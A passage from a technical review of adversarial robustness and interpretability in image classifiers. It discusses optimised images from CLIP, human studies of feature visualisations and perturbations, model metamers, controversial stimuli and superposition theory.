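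With the same method, they reconstructed photographs from CLIP's 512-number representations, filled in missing regions, and transferred styles. They show examples but no quality scores, so it's hard to compare the method with other image generators.

### Why the parametrisation favours broad shapes

P₂₂₄ alone could produce almost any image, so the additional components change which images the optimiser reaches first rather than which images are possible. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why this works. Part of the reason follows from the chain rule.

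Ignoring the tanh, suppose the gradient has the same small value g at every pixel in one colour. An ordinary gradient step with learning rate η changes each pixel by ηg. The one value in P₁ controls all 50,176 pixels, so its derivative is 50,176g, and a step on P₁ changes every pixel by 50,176ηg. If the gradient instead alternates between g and −g from one pixel to the next, the contributions cancel and P₁ doesn't change. The same learning rate therefore produces much larger steps for broad patterns than for fine ones.

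This also affects the frequency spectrum, which describes how much of a picture is broad patterns and how much is fine detail. In natural photographs, the power of a pattern that repeats f times across the picture is roughly proportional to 1/f². Fort and Whitaker found the same spectrum in their generated images and take it as a sign that the method guides the optimisation towards natural-looking solutions.

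A rough calculation suggests that this spectrum would appear whether or not the picture showed anything. A component of r by r pixels can contain patterns with up to about r/2 repeats, and by the chain rule it multiplies their step size by (224/r)². Adding up the components that can contain a pattern with f repeats gives

Σ from r = 2f to 224 of (224/r)² ≈ 224² / 2f,

as long as f is well below 112. If the gradient were pure noise, with equal strength at every frequency, the first step would give each pattern a strength proportional to 1/f and so a power proportional to 1/f². The result would look like clouds. The spectrum is therefore mostly evidence about the parametrisation, and the recognisable content has to come from CLIP.

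In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) also generate images from coarse to fine with an unmodified CLIP, but they represent the image with a small neural network whose layers handle different frequencies. Their method includes an "adversarially robust initialization", so it is a less clear example of doing without robustness.

### Pictures of what a word means to a model

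A January 2026 study used Direct Ascent Synthesis to investigate models that process both images and text. In these models, a vision encoder turns an image into a list of activations, one per patch, and a language model processes them together with the text. Earlier research had suggested that the language model represents a pictured object and its name similarly only in its middle and late layers.

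In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 3 4B's activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then optimised an image, written as a sum of 23 components from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels, until the average activation of its patches at that layer was close to the result. They asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

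When the question named the category, as in "what animal is in the image", GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals made from layer 1, about 70% of the seasons and about half of the activities. The result for seasons is less impressive because guessing among the four would give 25%. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals, at about 45%. It failed to recognise famous people at every layer.

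At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell almost to zero in nearly all the categories that had worked earlier. InternVL 3 8B, which Wybitul and colleagues tested only on animals, showed no such drop. They point out that a failure may come from the optimisation, so their results can show that the representations match but not that they differ.

The animal results are good evidence of some match in the language model's first layer, though by then the image has passed through the whole vision encoder. The pictures are less useful for showing people how the model represents a concept. Many of those that GPT-5 recognised would be hard for a person to recognise, and some contained the concept's written name instead of a picture of it.

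### Separating the network from the parametrisation

Direct Ascent Synthesis produces recognisable volcanoes and city skylines from CLIP, although CLIP isn't robust even to changes of 1/255. A network can therefore produce recognisable optimised images without being robust, and one that produces only noise under plain pixel optimisation may still have learned something about what objects look like.

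The same mechanism may explain the images from the multi-resolution classifier, even though Fort and Lakshminarayanan made them with ordinary gradient steps on the pixels. That classifier shrinks the image internally. The gradient from the 4 by 4 version spreads smoothly over blocks of about 8 by 8 pixels, so each step again favours broad patterns. The random noise and shifts inside the classifier also act as augmentations. Its optimised images could be recognisable mainly because of how it processes its input, which would fit with its low robust accuracy.

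Optimised images can still be informative when researchers change only the network and keep the starting image, parametrisation and augmentations the same. Engstrom and colleagues nearly did this with their standard and robust ResNet-50s, so the difference between the two sets of images must come from the networks. A similar comparison with Direct Ascent Synthesis would show how much adversarial training adds when the parametrisation already favours broad shapes.

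## What experiments with people show

Most claims that an optimised image is recognisable have relied on the researchers' own judgement. Experiments with outside participants have tested whether people can tell what a unit inside a network responds to, whether images optimised on a robust network change what people see, and whether robust networks and people classify images the same way. A network could do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others.

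### Telling what a unit responds to

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine networks, including a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They chose 84 units at random from each. In every trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very little, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The screen also showed 18 reference images, nine for strong activation and nine for weak. In one version of the test these were other ImageNet photographs, and in the other they were feature visualisations, which are images synthesised to activate the unit.

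For each network and type of reference image, the researchers recruited people until 63 had passed the attention checks. Each person answered 40 questions, so every unit received 30 answers. The whole study collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the checks.

With photographs as references, people were correct about 80% of the time for all the networks, and few of the differences between networks were significant. With feature visualisations, they did worse for every network tested. (The researchers left out the two image transformers because there was no accepted way to visualise their units.) With visualisations, the robust ResNet-50 scored substantially higher than the standard one, and significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier. But even for the robust ResNet-50, photographs helped people far more than feature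 visualisations did.

The result supports the claim by Engstrom and colleagues that robust training makes feature visualisations more informative, this time with other people's answers as evidence. It gives less support to the idea that the units themselves become easier to understand, since robust training made little difference when people learned about the units from photographs. The GoogLeNet result suggests that a standard network can have useful visualisations. Researchers had developed and tuned the method mainly on that network, but Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two important settings separately for each unit to make the comparison fairer.

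The test favours photographs because the reference photographs and those in the question come from the same extreme end of the unit's responses to ImageNet, so they often show the same kind of scene. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its reference photographs would mostly show birds, and a participant could match one bird to the others without realising that feathers mattered. A feature visualisation that showed only feathers would describe the unit better but might help less with the question.

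In a harder version of the test, the researchers took the photographs in the question from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. They ran it on the standard ResNet-50 and on one trained with CLIP's method. Scores fell sharply with reference photographs and almost to chance with feature visualisations. They didn't include the robust ResNet-50, so its advantage may be limited to the most extreme images. In the main experiment, people's more confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks with reference photographs, but for two networks at most with feature visualisations.

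Later research has concentrated on better methods and automatic measurements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a summary of its work, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that its researchers built accurate networks with nearly arbitrary feature visualisations. This shows that a feature visualisation needn't have any connection to how the network works. The researchers also developed an automatic estimate of how well people will understand a unit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) checks other automatic measures against user studies, and finds larger differences between common networks than Zimmermann and colleagues did.

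In a small blind test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated the clarity of images for 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features. A new visualisation method had the highest ratings of the three compared. Clarity ratings are weaker evidence than correct predictions, especially since people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy when they used feature visualisations in the earlier experiment. For robust networks, most of the evidence from experiments with people still comes from one pair of ResNet-50s.

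### Changing what people report seeing

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people adversarially perturbed photographs of animals. They computed the perturbations by projected gradient descent on four versions of a ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants viewed images for 200 milliseconds each and chose one of nine labels, such as "dog", "frog" or "crab", for each image.

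Perturbations made with the standard network had almost no effect on people, even at an ℓ2 size of 30. At the same size, perturbations made with the network trained at a budget of 3 changed people's answers about 90% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers aimed each perturbation at a particular class, and people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This suggests that the perturbations did more than make the pictures unrecognisable, which could have explained the 90% figure alone, because random guessing among nine labels would miss the original class 89% of the time. Blending in part of a photograph of the target class, within the same limit, had no measurable effect.

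An ℓ2 size of 30 is ten times the budget used to train the most effective network. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by about 20 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Gaziv and colleagues call this a low budget because random noise of that size doesn't stop people recognising objects, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But 30 is close to the limit of 40 that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate whole images from coloured noise. If the attack has drawn a visible cat over a dog, a person who answers "cat" hasn't made a mistake. The "wormholes" in the title of Gaziv and colleagues' paper are therefore better evidence that robust networks can be used to draw recognisable animals with relatively small changes to an image than that human vision has a hidden flaw.

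The effect doesn't depend much on the starting picture. People chose the target class 55% of the time when the attack started from arbitrary photographs found online and 70% of the time when it started from random noise. However, the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some target classes. A faint resemblance may be enough for people to choose the target class when they have only nine labels to choose from.

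The amount and type of robust training matter more. The network trained at a budget of 3 was much more effective than the one trained at 1, but raising the budget to 10 brought no further gain. Networks trained against ℓ∞ changes had a significantly weaker effect on people than those trained against ℓ2 changes. This difference is more direct evidence than the single case of horses, zebras and blue sky that the training norm affects optimised images.

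Gaziv and colleagues also compared people's sensitivity to perturbations with a network's. A perturbation works best on the network used to design it, and nobody can compute gradients through a person, so they used a second robust network of the same design, trained from different random weights, for the comparison. People needed perturbations about twice as large to be affected as often as this second network.

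*L-WISE* (2024) applied such image changes to help people learn to recognise unfamiliar categories. It used a robust network to select training pictures of suitable difficulty and to exaggerate what distinguished the categories. The pictures became harder and the exaggeration weaker as training went on. Participants trained this way finished sooner and were more accurate on unmodified test images.

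### Recordings from monkeys

Follow-up work has tested whether a network can be used to control individual groups of neurons. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. On the first day they measured how about ten sites responded to photographs. Overnight they fitted a network to those responses and used it to design faint image changes that should activate chosen sites without affecting the others. They tested the changed images the next day.

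In four experiments with mixed targets in three monkeys, activity typically moved in the intended direction by 2.7 standard units of each site's normal variation. The unintended change was less than half as large. The network predicted fairly well which combinations of sites would be easiest to activate, but it overestimated how far their activity would move.

In a demonstration closer to natural viewing, the researchers treated the columns of the MIT logo as eleven target patterns of activity across six recording dimensions. They designed image changes to produce each pattern, and the averaged recordings showed a recognisable logo. Each photograph needed different changes. Based on the network's predictions, no fixed perturbation would have a consistent effect when added to arbitrary images, although universal perturbations do fool standard classifiers.

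These are measurements of neurons, so they don't establish what the monkeys saw, let alone what a person would see. Reznik and colleagues cite them as evidence that adversarially trained networks resemble biological vision. They also cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues in which such networks controlled neurons more strongly than non-robust ones did.

### Images that a network can't tell apart

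Adversarial examples expose changes that a network reacts to and people ignore, while metamers can expose changes that people notice and the network ignores. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and changed it until the network's activations at a chosen stage nearly matched those for a photograph. Engstrom and colleagues used the same kind of search for representation inversion, but Feather and colleagues applied it at many stages and asked people to classify the results. If the network ignores only what people ignore, a metamer of an elephant photograph should still look like an elephant to people, even if the two images differ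 in other ways.

About 20 people took part in each experiment and sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For ten standard networks, people recognised metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell almost to chance by the last stages. The ten included the two networks that ranked highest at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. Neither training without labels nor training on images with altered textures helped.

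Adversarial training made late-stage metamers more recognisable in every version the researchers tried. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect, so the improvement doesn't come simply from training on noisy images. But even the best late-stage metamers were harder to recognise than ordinary photographs.

Feather and colleagues also tested whether better optimisation could replace robust training. When generating metamers from a standard AlexNet, an older convolutional network, they added a penalty that favours smooth images. People recognised more of these metamers than those made without the penalty, but fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

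### More robustness doesn't guarantee better metamers

Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of the last-stage metamers was 0.73. Most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

The same pattern appeared in two modified AlexNets, one that blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution and one that begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex and adds noise during training. They were about equally robust, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more often, particularly those from its middle stages. How a network handles fine detail can therefore affect its optimised images separately from its robustness.

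A classifier can have either robustness or recognisable metamers without the other, because the two properties constrain different sets of images. Robustness requires the classifier to keep its answer for images close to a photograph. For its metamers to be recognisable, every image that produces the same activations as the photograph must look like the same thing to people, however far it is from the photograph. A classifier that reduced every picture to a few coarse blocks of colour might resist fine perturbations very well, but any picture with the same blocks would be a metamer, including many that people couldn't recognise.

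Feather and colleagues found that whether other networks recognised a network's metamers was a good predictor of whether people would. A standard network must therefore ignore many differences that other networks do not. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these peculiarities, since it made the metamers more recognisable to both other networks and people.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) followed up this finding in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They optimised each image on several networks in turn to match the photograph's activations in all of them. Groups of convolutional networks gave recognisable late-stage metamers, whether or not the networks had robust training. Groups of robust transformers gave natural-looking images that scored poorly for recognisability.

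These scores came from other networks and image-quality measures, with no human participants. The correlation that Feather and colleagues found gives some reason to accept network scores in place of human judgements, but it came from metamers of single networks. An image optimised on several networks at once may score well on networks in general without being equally clear to people. The single convolutional network in the comparison was a VGG19, which wasn't in any of the groups, so part of the improvement could come from using different networks.

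### Making robust classifiers disagree

Testing where class boundaries lie requires images that the candidate models classify differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced such "controversial stimuli" in 2020, using small pictures of digits and CIFAR-10 objects. People mostly agreed with the robust network on images optimised to make it disagree with a standard one. Images optimised to make two robust networks disagree were often unrecognisable. A network that confidently labels a meaningless picture has failed, but researchers learn little from that failure about the boundary between, for example, lions and trucks.

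Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among images that the generator BigGAN can produce. They used four ImageNet classifiers trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. The first two are convolutional networks and the others are transformers. For classifiers f and g and two classes A and B, the search minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x).

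The loss is low only if f is confident that the image x shows A and g is confident that it shows B. BigGAN makes an image from 128 random numbers and a description of the class. The search could change all of those numbers and the mixture of A and B in the description. In each round it generated 22 candidate images, scored them and moved towards the better ones. It didn't use gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it.

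The researchers used eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, container ship and garbage truck, which give 56 ordered pairs of classes. They kept three images for each of these pairs and each of the six pairs of classifiers, for a total of 1,008 images. Each of 60 people judged 168 images, so every image had ten judgements. Participants had unlimited time to choose between the two classes and say whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

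| Prediction of a person's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| By each of the four classifiers | made to split it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| By each of the four classifiers | made to split two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| By 17 further robust classifiers | all 1,008 | 60.7–73.2%, mean 67.3% |
| By one other person | all 1,008 | 81.3% |
| By the majority of the other nine people | all 1,008 | 85.9% |

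On the images used for the top row, a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. People saw much the same thing in these odd images, so human indecision can't explain the classifiers' low agreement.

### Why the four classifiers score about 50%

The apparent complete failure in the top row of the table is largely a result of the experiment's design. Suppose ResNet-101 classifies an image as a lion and Swin-L classifies it as a garbage truck. If eight of the ten people choose "lion", ResNet-101 agrees with 80% of them and Swin-L with 20%. The two figures add up to 100% whatever people choose, because the classifiers always give opposite answers.

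The same is true of every image, so the average for each pair of classifiers has to be 50%. Each classifier belongs to three pairs, and each pair has the same number of images, so the average over all four classifiers has to be 50% as well. The four reported figures, 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, have a mean of exactly 50%.

Reznik and colleagues point out that the result for any single classifier was not inevitable. When they simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with a realistic amount of variation, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. This is correct, but the four classifiers could not all have scored that highly at once. If one had reached 86%, the other three would have averaged about 38%.

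The top row shows that none of the four classifiers is much closer to people than the others on these images. In the six pairwise comparisons, people's choices matched one classifier between 42.1% and 57.9% of the time, and no split differed significantly from an even one. The pattern was the same for images that all ten people classified alike, where the four classifiers agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

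This is good evidence that each of these robust classifiers can be confidently wrong about an image that people find clear. The search selected images on which at least one of the two classifiers had to disagree with any given person, so the result does not show that the classifiers are wrong about half of all clear images.

### What the further classifiers add

The 17 further classifiers from RobustBench were not used to make or choose the images. Their scores don't have to average 50%, and all of them could in principle have agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. Reznik and colleagues also excluded networks built from any of the original four classifiers, and smaller versions of two of those four.

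They also make the comparison with people fairer. An attacker can search for weaknesses specific to one network, but nobody can do the same to an individual person, who might have some too. Here, the search targeted neither the 17 classifiers nor the participants. The fairest human standard is the 81.3% agreement between two individuals, since the majority of nine people is more reliable than any one of them. The classifiers fell 14.0 percentage points short of this standard (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0), which put them a little over half of the way from the 50% expected by guessing to human agreement.

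On average, two of these classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, almost the same rate as between a classifier and a person. If they all shared one non-human way of dividing the images, they would agree with one another more than with people. This result and the higher scores of the original four on images aimed at other networks suggest that many of the errors are specific to individual networks, as Feather and colleagues found for metamers.

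The 67.3% still isn't an estimate of how often robust classifiers agree with people about photographs. The images are mixtures of two classes, chosen because they confused two robust networks, and similar networks may share some of that confusion. The two-choice format also hides cases where a person would have said the image showed neither class. Some variation between people is real, too. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) found that people disagreed about images generated near networks' class boundaries, and that a small amount of data on individuals was enough to model their differences.

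Among the 17 classifiers, accuracy under attack did not correlate significantly with human agreement. A sample this small could miss a moderate correlation, but the original four classifiers show no sign of one either. On images made so that other networks would disagree about them, ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more than Swin-L did, although under AutoAttack ResNet-101 is the least robust of the four and Swin-L the most. All 21 classifiers were robust, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to people. The 2020 experiments with small images suggest that it can.

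### Reaching a class and finding its boundary

Gaziv and colleagues could change most people's answers to a chosen class, while Reznik and colleagues found images on which robust classifiers disagreed with nearly everyone. These results are compatible because the two studies searched for different kinds of images. A targeted attack with a large budget keeps raising the score of one class, and it works on people if the image ends up well inside the region that both they and the network assign to that class. This can happen even if the network's boundary is in a different place from theirs. The twofold difference in sensitivity already indicated that the boundaries differ.

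The search for controversial images targets places where boundaries differ. These places are mostly outside the small neighbourhoods around photographs where adversarial training controls the network's answers, so improving robust accuracy does not necessarily correct the differences. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images in each class look like, as well as which label fits best. On small pictures, such classifiers had predicted people's choices better than purely discriminative ones, which learn only to separate the classes.

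The type of robust training may also explain some of the contrast. The perturbations that changed people's answers most came from networks trained against ℓ2 changes, whereas all the classifiers in the disagreement experiment were developed for ℓ∞. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from ℓ∞-trained networks influenced people less, so the classifications of ℓ2-trained networks might also match people's better on controversial images. Reznik and colleagues leave other kinds of robustness as an open question.

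## Whether robust training untangles a network's internal features

Some units respond to several unrelated things, and even a good picture of what activates such a unit can't fully explain it. A common explanation for these units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as fur, that the network represents as a direction in the layer's activations. When features outnumber dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition, which might make robust classifiers easier to interpret.

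### Three features in two dimensions

The activations of a layer with two units are points in a plane. Suppose the layer represents fur, wheels and feathers by three directions of length 1 at equal angles:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃ in an image, the activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The next layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h and vⱼ. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

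vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The sum is interference from the other features. Any two of the three directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength.

| Strengths of fur, wheels, feathers | Readings | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
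| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A ReLU sets negative readings to zero, which removes the interference when only one feature is present. When two or three are present, the readings are wrong. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most images.

An attacker can create combinations of features that rarely occur naturally. Suppose an image has fur at strength 0.6 and nothing else, and a detector detects fur when its reading is above 0.45. The attacker can change each feature's strength by 0.1. If every feature had its own dimension, the attacker could lower the fur reading only to 0.5. In the plane, the attacker can also raise wheels and feathers to 0.1, which lowers the fur reading by a further 0.05 each. The reading falls to 0.4, and the detector misses the fur.

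The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. When the three directions are equally spaced, a classifier that picks the highest reading always picks the strongest feature, because each reading equals 1.5aⱼ minus half the sum of all the strengths. But if the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), the same classifier can fail. When the features have strengths 0.50, 0.51 and 0, it correctly picks the second. Raising the third strength to 0.1 changes the first two readings to 0.44 and 0.43, so the classifier picks the first feature, although the second is still the strongest.

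### From overlap to vulnerability

An attacker who changes the strengths by an ℓ2 size of ε can move the reading of feature j by at most ε times the length of the list (vⱼ · v₁, …, vⱼ · vₙ). Without overlap, this list contains a single 1 and zeros, so its length is 1. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared length averages at least n/m across features. In the triangle, it is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3/2. The square of the largest change an attacker can make to a reading therefore grows, on average, at least in proportion to the number of features per dimension, so a network with less superposition should be more robust.

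Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that compress a list of features and reconstruct it. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and correlated closely with the number of features per dimension.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can set each feature's strength directly. With an image classifier, the attacker changes pixels, and a pixel change of a given size may affect some features strongly and others hardly at all. The number of features therefore isn't enough to predict how vulnerable the classifier is.

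Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on a toy classification task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. They could therefore check whether an attack had changed the correct answer. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

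They also trained image transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When an attack changed the prediction for a CIFAR-10 image from truck to car, the overlaps between class directions predicted how the other eight scores would change. The correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because with two units all ten scores depend on only two numbers, so genuinely changing the image from a truck to a car would probably move the other scores in much the same way.

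The lower figure suggests that overlap between class directions explains little about attacks on networks with enough room for every class. Yet standard CIFAR-10 networks of ordinary width still fail on every image at the usual attack budget. Overlap in earlier layers may explain this, but Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. The triangle shows that whether it is sufficient depends on the arrangement and on how the network uses the readings.

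### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by training 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 100% and 10% of the time. Models store more features when the features are sparser. They then attacked each model with an ℓ2 budget equal to 10% of the average input norm and measured the increase in reconstruction error. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped where the models arranged features in opposite pairs. In such a pair, one feature makes the other's reading negative, and the ReLU sets that reading to zero.

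Changing how often features occur also changes the data used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing standard and adversarially trained models on the same data. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models, average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard model.

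Less superposition doesn't account for the whole gain in robustness, because many of the adversarially trained models were more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, which fits the example with uneven angles.

### Sparse autoencoders on a robust ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x and computes a longer vector z = ReLU(Wx + b), in which most entries should be zero. It reconstructs x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each non-zero entry of z. Training typically minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries, λ‖z‖₁. Some versions instead keep only the k largest entries.

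Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ImageNet ResNet-18s, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With 8, 16 or 32 active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that the more robust networks have less superposition, since heavily overlapping features should be harder to separate. They say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

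A plausible explanation is that robust training removes some features, which leaves the autoencoder less to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap as much as before. With two active entries, an autoencoder can reconstruct two features at right angles more easily than four, although neither set is in superposition. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which rules out their overall size as the explanation but not their variety.

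They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351. The increases in earlier stages were much smaller, and the one-step attack raised the last-stage count only to 128. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features, so the result fits the theory. But an autoencoder may also activate more features for any unusual input. Random noise and unfamiliar photographs would have been useful controls.

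Gorton and Lewis give widths of 256 to 2,048 for the network's four stages, but Stevinson and colleagues give 512 for ResNet-18's final representation. Either the widths or the name of the network must be wrong.

### Which features robust training drops

Adversarial training could reduce superposition by moving feature directions apart or by removing some of them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined this with the same toy model of 100 features and 20 hidden units, counting a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained model dropped more features than the standard one at all four sparsity levels in the experiment. He chose those levels because the difference appeared there consistently, so the result doesn't hold for every level of sparsity.

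He then labelled 30 features robust in advance and multiplied them by 6.0, and labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied them by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. The standard model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels, so the small size of the non-robust features alone doesn't explain why the adversarially trained model dropped them.

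The attack budget largely explains it. At the highest sparsity level, each feature is present 10% of the time, with a value between 0.9 and 1 before scaling. A typical input therefore contains three robust features of about 5.7 each and seven non-robust ones of about 0.19. The budget is 10% of the average input length, which is a little under 1. Erasing all seven non-robust features takes an ℓ2 change of only about 0.5, but erasing one robust feature takes about 5.7. The model gains little from representing the non-robust features because the attacker can overwrite all of them.

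The experiment shows how dropping features can reduce superposition, but the sharp division between robust and non-robust features comes from the data. Image features probably vary continuously in how easily an attacker can change them. The model also reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, so "non-robust" here means small enough to overwrite. Ilyas and colleagues use the term for features that are predictive of a class but fragile.

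Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the kept ones. But his formula multiplies W by its transpose in the order that compares the 20 hidden units with one another, not the 100 features, so this part of the explanation is hard to assess.

Dropping features doesn't necessarily remove superposition. The 30 that remain still outnumber the 20 dimensions, though the model now represents 1.5 features per dimension instead of five.

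### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition across many image classifiers, and found that it often doesn't. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share of the total activation over many images, pᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

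F = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

They measure superposition as F/N, where N is the number of units in the layer. Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. In a layer with two units, F/N would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

On 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five units, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the models' weights. Bereska and colleagues then adversarially trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes and the network width, and compared each network's number of effective features with that of the same network after standard training.

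| Network | Data | Change in effective features |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected and convolutional | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes | up to double |
| Fully connected and convolutional | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | down by up to 60% |
| One layer, 8 units or filters | MNIST, any number of classes | down |
| One layer, 512 units or 64 filters | MNIST, even with ten classes | up |
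| ResNet-18, early layers | CIFAR-10 | down by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, late layers | CIFAR-10 | up to four times as many |

Bereska and colleagues report that adversarial training adds effective features when the task is simple and the network large, and removes them when the task is hard or the network small. The statistical trends support both parts. Each increase in the number of classes, from two to three, five and ten, lowered the change in feature count at a training budget of 0.3 by about 22% of the standard network's count. Narrowing the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width eliminated the increase in its late layers.

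Exceptions included fully connected networks that had fewer effective features for two classes than for three. With three classes, a budget of 0.1 often raised the count and 0.3 lowered it. The effect sizes reported for ResNet-18 are also inconsistent, which makes them less reliable than the direction of the effect. For a network of double width, Bereska and colleagues give a slope of nearly 80 per unit of budget, which would mean about 25 times as many features at a budget of 0.3, but the largest increase they describe is fourfold.

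### Do more effective features mean more superposition?

The number of effective features can rise without new features appearing. In the four-feature example, making the shares equal raises F from 2.6 to 4. Adversarial training might have a similar effect if it stops a network from relying mostly on a few features. The formula also contains no angles, so it doesn't directly measure how much the features overlap.

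Even a real increase in the number of effective features need not involve superposition. If a layer of 512 units goes from 50 effective features to 100, the ratio of features to units (F/N) rises from about 0.1 to 0.2, and each feature could still have its own unit. Bereska and colleagues put the limit for storing features without interference at F/N = 1. Their comparisons are relative to the standard network, so they don't show which networks exceeded that limit. The wide networks on two-class problems seem the least likely to have done so.

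These results count against the claim that robust networks always represent less, but they don't directly contradict Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a ResNet-18 trained on it is probably in the regime where robust training removes features. The same network has much more spare capacity on CIFAR-10. The two studies also measure different things, and activations can become easier to reconstruct while the shares of the features become more even. Calculating both measures and the overlap between estimated directions on the same networks would separate these explanations.

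### Fine-tuning a vision transformer on blur and noise

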